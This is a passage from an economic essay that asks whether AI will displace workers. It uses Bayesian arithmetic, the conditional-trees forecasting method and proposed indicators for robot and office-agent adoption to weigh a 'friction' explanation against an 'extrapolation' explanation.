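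Routine jobs lost in these recessions did not return, which probably reflects automation to some extent, because a purely temporary drop in orders would not explain it. But the data cover only four recessions, one of them caused by a pandemic, and routine jobs are common in industries such as manufacturing that do badly in any downturn.

If the pattern holds for AI, a quiet labor market during an expansion is weak evidence against later displacement, because the market would look much the same whether or not displacement was coming. A quiet market should change someone's view of whether AI will displace many people within ten years only if AI that was going to do so would probably have disrupted the labor market by now.

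| If AI will displace many people, firms would | Chance of a quiet market now | Chance of mass displacement after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Cut jobs steadily | 20% | 8% |
| Wait for a recession | 80% | 27% |

The last column is 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7 × 0.95), where q is the figure in the middle column. Four years of stable employment should lower the estimated probability of mass displacement a great deal if firms would cut jobs steadily, but hardly at all if they would wait before cutting.

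The same reasoning could excuse a failed forecast indefinitely, but a recession could test it. If exposed occupations shrank no more than in earlier recessions, the argument would be much weaker. That test may be some way off. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that in November Goldman expected low hiring and few layoffs to continue for another year.

Timing also matters to the workers. People who lose AI-exposed jobs already take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over are affected most, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An earlier Goldman analysis found that losing a job to technology during a recession adds roughly another three weeks (Fortune, 2026).

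### How much a steady unemployment rate can hide

Even without a delay, a small group can lose a lot of work before the national unemployment rate moves noticeably. The rise in the rate is roughly:

ΔU = s × d × u

Here, s is the group's share of the labor force, d is the share of the group that loses work or never gets hired, and u is the share of those people who end up unemployed. The others find different jobs, stay in education or stop looking. When robots reduced employment, about three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labor force, which would make u about 25 percent.

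The table shows the largest share of a group that could lose work without raising the unemployment rate by more than 0.3 percentage points, assuming a smaller rise would go unnoticed among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

| Group's share of the labor force | u = 25% | u = 50% | u = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 5% | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| 20% | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. These exposed young workers are therefore at most 5.7 percent of all workers, so the middle row, at 5 percent, is a reasonable approximation. In a labor force of about 170 million, 5 percent is 8.5 million people. If about 2 million of them lost work and a quarter of those became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise from 4.2 to 4.5 percent.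 With the same quarter becoming unemployed, the full 19 percent shortfall would add only about 0.24 points.

As the bottom row shows, if entry-level and experienced office workers together made up a fifth of the labor force, they could not lose more than about 6 percent of their jobs without noticeably raising the unemployment rate, even if only a quarter of those who lost jobs became unemployed. The steady unemployment rate, 4.2 percent in June 2026, is therefore strong evidence that AI had not yet displaced office workers on a large scale, but it is very weak evidence about whether a 23-year-old could still find a first job in an exposed occupation.

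## Which indicators would separate the two explanations

New data can help decide between the friction and extrapolation explanations only where their predictions differ, and for many of the most closely watched figures they do not.

### How far one result should move a belief

Someone first has to state the dispute precisely enough for one side to turn out wrong. One version is: "By 2030, general-purpose systems will remove more than half of the engineering cost of each new task." If the extrapolation explanation is right, this should come true, and if the friction explanation is right, it should not. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of a new result:

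New belief = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability someone assigned to the extrapolation explanation before seeing the result, a is the chance of that result if the extrapolation explanation is right, and b is its chance if the friction explanation is right. The table applies the rule to two possible results, starting from even odds and using invented values for a and b.

| Result | a | b | Belief in extrapolation if it happens | Belief if it does not |
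|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering hours per new task fall by three-quarters | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% | 27% |
| Benchmark scores keep rising | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |

Rising benchmark scores barely help separate the two explanations because both allow for better models. A stall in the scores would help more, but the chance of a stall is estimated here at only 15 percent. Benchmark scores would also leave much of the wider dispute unsettled, since Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI. A benchmark is more useful if it also shows how much setup each new kind of task needed, as the Remote Labor Index did by using the same agent setup for every project.

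Low national unemployment wouldn't separate the two explanations either. It could stay low because AI is hard to install, because firms are waiting for a recession to cut staff, or because displaced workers find other jobs.

A trend that began before the technology is also poor evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 national figures for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026 it found strong evidence in two of them, mild evidence in three and none in seven. One of the two is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which counts as strong evidence because it keeps rising. But the lab calls this a long-running trend, so the share might well have kept rising without AI.

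### The conditional-trees method

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a systematic way to find informative questions. For a study published in 2024, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The study was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so its questions are of little use for forecasting jobs, but the method could work for any long-range dispute. Each interview took about an hour:

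1. The interviewee estimated the probability of extinction.
2. The interviewee listed events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot.
3. The interviewee chose the best of these events and gave a new estimate, assuming it had happened.
4. The interviewer repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

The answers form a tree in which each event changes the odds of what follows. A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with definite criteria, and sometimes had to use awkward substitutes. For example, one expert's event was the development of AI that plans and understands its strategic position, and the team asked whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90 percent confident such an AI existed.

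Superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues combined these answers into a value of information:

Value = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the forecaster's probability for the final outcome before learning the answer, and q is the probability after. D is zero if the answer changes nothing and grows as q moves away from p. An event that would greatly change the forecast still has a low value if it almost certainly won't happen. Dividing the value by the entropy of the final outcome gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average.

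By this measure, answering the question about engineering hours in the table above would remove 19 percent of the uncertainty, about 13 times as much as the 1.4 percent removed by answering the question about benchmark scores.

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. One of the better ones, about whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years, removed 1.7 percent of the uncertainty, while a popular question about language models and chess removed almost none. Even the best question in the study, about an ineffectual response to large-scale deaths caused by AI, removed only 6.3 percent, so a single indicator is unlikely to settle a long-range dispute.

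The ninefold difference is weak evidence for the method. Only seven or eight superforecasters rated the questions, so one person's strong opinion could dominate an average. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had also passed an earlier screening for informativeness, while the researchers chose the others for their popularity. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the screening. No one knows yet whether the forecasters will change their minds as much as they predicted.

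People can even disagree about which direction an event should shift their views. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought extinction more likely after a serious warning incident, when such an incident might also prompt governments to act. The growth of AI companies' forward-deployed engineering teams is similarly ambiguous.

### Bringing a practitioner and a forecaster closer together

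McCaslin and colleagues also define a value of discrimination, which estimates how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. Suppose a practitioner gives the extrapolation explanation a 20 percent chance and a forecaster gives it 80 percent. They agree that a large fall in engineering hours has a 70 percent chance if that explanation is right and a 20 percent chance if the other one is. If the fall happens, the practitioner moves to 47 percent and the forecaster to 93 percent, so they still disagree a good deal. After three independent results of the same strength, they would be at 91 and 99 percent.

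The results have to be independent. Three reports about robots that run the same model are much weaker evidence than three reports about robots that run different models.

The practitioner and the forecaster also have to agree on the odds before they see the result. Otherwise the practitioner can dismiss a success as an easy case, and the forecaster can dismiss a failure as temporary. They may also disagree about which questions matter. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that two people who disagree should each assign probabilities to the other's questions. The practitioner might learn that the forecaster had never considered acceptance tests, and the forecaster might learn that the practitioner had assumed a separate training program for every part.

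### Indicators for physical work

Physical and office work need separate lists of indicators, and beliefs about automation in each should be updated separately. If an AI agent learns to process a new kind of invoice from written instructions, that is evidence about office work, but only weak evidence about whether a robot can learn to handle a new casting.

The thresholds in the table are judgments. Each marks a result that should be likely if the extrapolation explanation is right and unlikely if the friction explanation is right.

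| Indicator | If friction is right | If extrapolation is right | Threshold for extrapolation | Who publishes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering hours to give an installed robot another task, relative to its first | More than half | Less than a quarter | Median below 25% at 50 or more sites | Nobody | Firms may add only easy tasks |
| Time from pilot to normal production | Many months | Weeks | Median under 3 months, with abandoned pilots counted as failures | Nobody; companies announce single cases | Failed pilots go unreported |
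| Human help per hour of robot work | High again at each new site | Low at new sites too | Under 1 minute, a month after installation | California regulators for robotaxis; nobody for factories | Remote helpers may go uncounted |
| Success at unfamiliar sites without retraining | Far below success at familiar sites | Almost the same | At least 95% of whole tasks, and within 2 points of familiar sites | Figure, for one test in homes | The company picks the sites and tasks |
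| Share of robots installed without an integrator or in-house robot engineers | Small, mostly ready-made packages | Large, even at small firms | One in three at firms with under 100 workers | Nobody | The robot's maker may do the integrator's work |

Engineering hours per additional task come closest to measuring what the two sides disagree about. In the earlier cost example, engineering for a new task fell from $150,000 to either $20,000 or $120,000 (13 or 80 percent of the old cost). A result between 25 and 50 percent would suggest both explanations are partly right.

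The count should cover the hours of everyone who works at the customer's site or on the customer's particular task, including the supplier's own engineers. A young robot company may do this work for free to win its first customers. If the count covers only invoiced hours, integration will seem to have disappeared when the supplier is paying for it.

Measuring conventional robots at similar sites in the same year would also help. Hours might fall for every kind of robot because AI has made programming easier, and the comparison would show how much of the fall comes from generality. It would also guard against wrongly counting weak sales as evidence for the friction explanation. If general-purpose robots stopped improving, few firms would buy them, whatever the cost of installing good ones.

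Short demonstrations are weak evidence about how often robots need help. If a robot makes no errors in n tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The electronics robot that completed 2,283 tasks without an error could therefore still fail once in 761 tasks. At 13 seconds per task, that would be a stop every two and three-quarter hours. To show that a robot needs help less than once per eight-hour shift, a company would need about 24 hours of work without an intervention.

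The gap between a robot's success rates at familiar and unfamiliar sites matters more than its rate at unfamiliar sites alone. Figure's robot completed 56 percent of its trials in new homes. If its success rate would have been 58 percent in homes where it had trained, its skills transferred almost perfectly and it only needs to get better at the chores. A rate of 95 percent there would mean that the supplier still has to prepare the robot for each home.

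The share of robots that firms install without an integrator would show whether automation is reaching new customers. According to the research group EIG, 12 percent of American manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, sixty years after a factory installed the first one. The share was 31 percent in transportation equipment. If the other establishments lack robots because of integration costs, many of them should adopt robots when installation becomes cheaper.

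Production and sales figures are less useful. Lee would see large numbers of cheap, durable humanoids as a sign of faster progress, but Lee and Cotra could agree on those numbers and still disagree about how much engineering each buyer needs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that firms in four countries expect to use considerably more robots and autonomous vehicles within three years. It will be worth checking whether they do, but firms could carry out these plans by hiring more integrators.

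### Indicators for office work

Office indicators should put more weight on checking and reorganization, because agents need so little physical installation.

| Indicator | If friction is right | If extrapolation is right | Threshold for extrapolation | Who publishes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and supplier hours before an agent does a new kind of task routinely | Weeks of work | A few hours | Median under 8 hours, without an engineer | Nobody | Firms may overlook their own staff's hours |
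| Time spent checking, relative to doing the task by hand | Falls slowly, because someone remains liable | Falls along with the error rate | Under 5%, with no rise in errors found later | Nobody; OpenAI and Epoch AI publish success rates | People may stop checking carefully |
| Share of firms using agents in core work without custom software or new procedures | Small | Large | Half of the firms that use agents | Census Bureau, in part | "Use" can mean anything from one email to a whole department |
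| Output per worker, relative to similar firms without AI | Grows mainly after reorganization | Grows soon after adoption | 10% higher within 2 years, without reorganization | Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks, from executives' estimates | Well-run firms may adopt first |
| Entry-level hiring in occupations where firms deploy agents | Falls slowly, if at all | Can fall within months | 20% lower than at similar firms within a year | Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP, but not by employer's use of agents | Remote work, interest rates and demand also affect hiring |

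The Census Bureau already collects some of the data about how firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a special set of AI questions that the bureau added to its business survey from November 2025. About 117,000 businesses answered, but the response rate was only about 10 percent, so the answers may not be typical. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said they used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Production and distribution were among the functions where firms used it least.

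Only 2 percent of firms in the survey reported that AI had reduced their employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that such cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in their operations to accommodate it. Once the analysis accounted for these differences, employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts.

That pattern fits the friction explanation, in which access to AI displaces few people until a firm reorganizes around it. But firms that already plan to cut staff may also invest more. Suppose the pattern had an 80 percent chance of appearing if friction is right and 50 percent if extrapolation is right. A reader who started at even odds would then give friction about a 62 percent chance. Job cuts at firms that had barely invested in reorganization would favor extrapolation, and the Census Bureau could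 look for them by repeating the questions.

Simple adoption rates are easy to misread because the survey question changed in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function. Figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply that adoption had reached just under 10 percent under the old wording, compared with about 18 percent under the new wording at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that it then stayed between 17 and 20 percent until May. Much of the apparent jump therefore probably came from the new question.

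Productivity estimates have a different problem, because they rely on executives' opinions. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* reports that American firms credited AI with raising labor productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected 3.0 percent in 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covers the United States and three other countries, found that more than 80 percent of firms had seen no effect on productivity or employment in three years. On average, those firms expected a productivity gain of only 1.4 percent over the next three.

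The surveys cover different firms, but the difference is large enough to make any threshold based on such opinions unreliable. Executives and employees also disagree about jobs. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent in three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Measured sales and hours would be better evidence, especially if researchers also knew what each firm had spent on training and new procedures. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that AI spending per employee is rising by half this year, to about $2,000, but this is consistent with both explanations, because some firms may be buying more AI because it is easy to use and others may be paying to fit it into their operations.

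Hiring matters most to workers, but of the office indicators it is the weakest test of the two explanations, because it also depends on customer demand and on how good firms expect future agents to be.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly payroll dashboard also leaves out some of the firms that matter. It follows 25,000 firms that stayed in the data for five years, which keeps changes in the sample from distorting the trend but excludes new companies built around agents and older competitors that closed after losing their customers.

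Studies of firms that adopted AI also disagree. The lab cites research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment at American firms that adopted AI fell sharply relative to other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such difference in Denmark. Neither country has a regular data series that links hiring to what each employer's AI agents do.

### Who could fill the gaps

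Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, writes that society is "flying blind" into a period of great change. The National Academies used the same phrase in a 2017 report on automation, but a later report describes enormous progress in the data since then. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) concludes that there are still no data of the scale and quality needed to follow AI's effects in real time. These views are compatible because researchers now know much more about who uses AI and who has a job, but still know very little about what it costs to put a system to work.

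For physical work, integrators could supply much of the missing information, since they need to estimate and track hours to price their projects. The International Federation of Robotics already collects installation figures by country and industry. It could also ask members for the hours spent on a robot's first and later tasks, the dates of the first pilot and the start of normal production, and who installed the robot. Publishing only medians for groups of firms would protect customers' secrets. Members would have to report every project begun in a given quarter, because voluntary reports of successes would be little better than today's announcements.

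Tests at unfamiliar sites need someone other than the robot's maker to choose the places and count the failures. A university or standards body could recruit homes and workshops, keep their addresses from the companies until the day of the test, and run the same tasks at a site where the robot has trained. In factories, robots could automatically log each time a person took control, but someone would still have to record visits to free a jammed part.

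For office work, AI companies know how many engineer-hours they spend on each customer and could publish the median for first projects and for later ones. Their customers would have to measure checking time, which they could do by timing reviews for a sample of tasks and later having a second person look for errors the first reviewer missed.

Governments are best placed to connect these costs with jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding questions about AI use to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, and questions about AI spending to the Census Bureau's annual economic survey. The household questions could link people's use of AI to changes in their work and pay, though the samples would be too small to show effects in narrow occupations. The Census Bureau could also ask businesses how many hours it took to get their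 latest AI system or robot to do a new task, and whether they hired outside engineers. Answers in broad ranges would be enough, since the two explanations' predictions differ by weeks of work.
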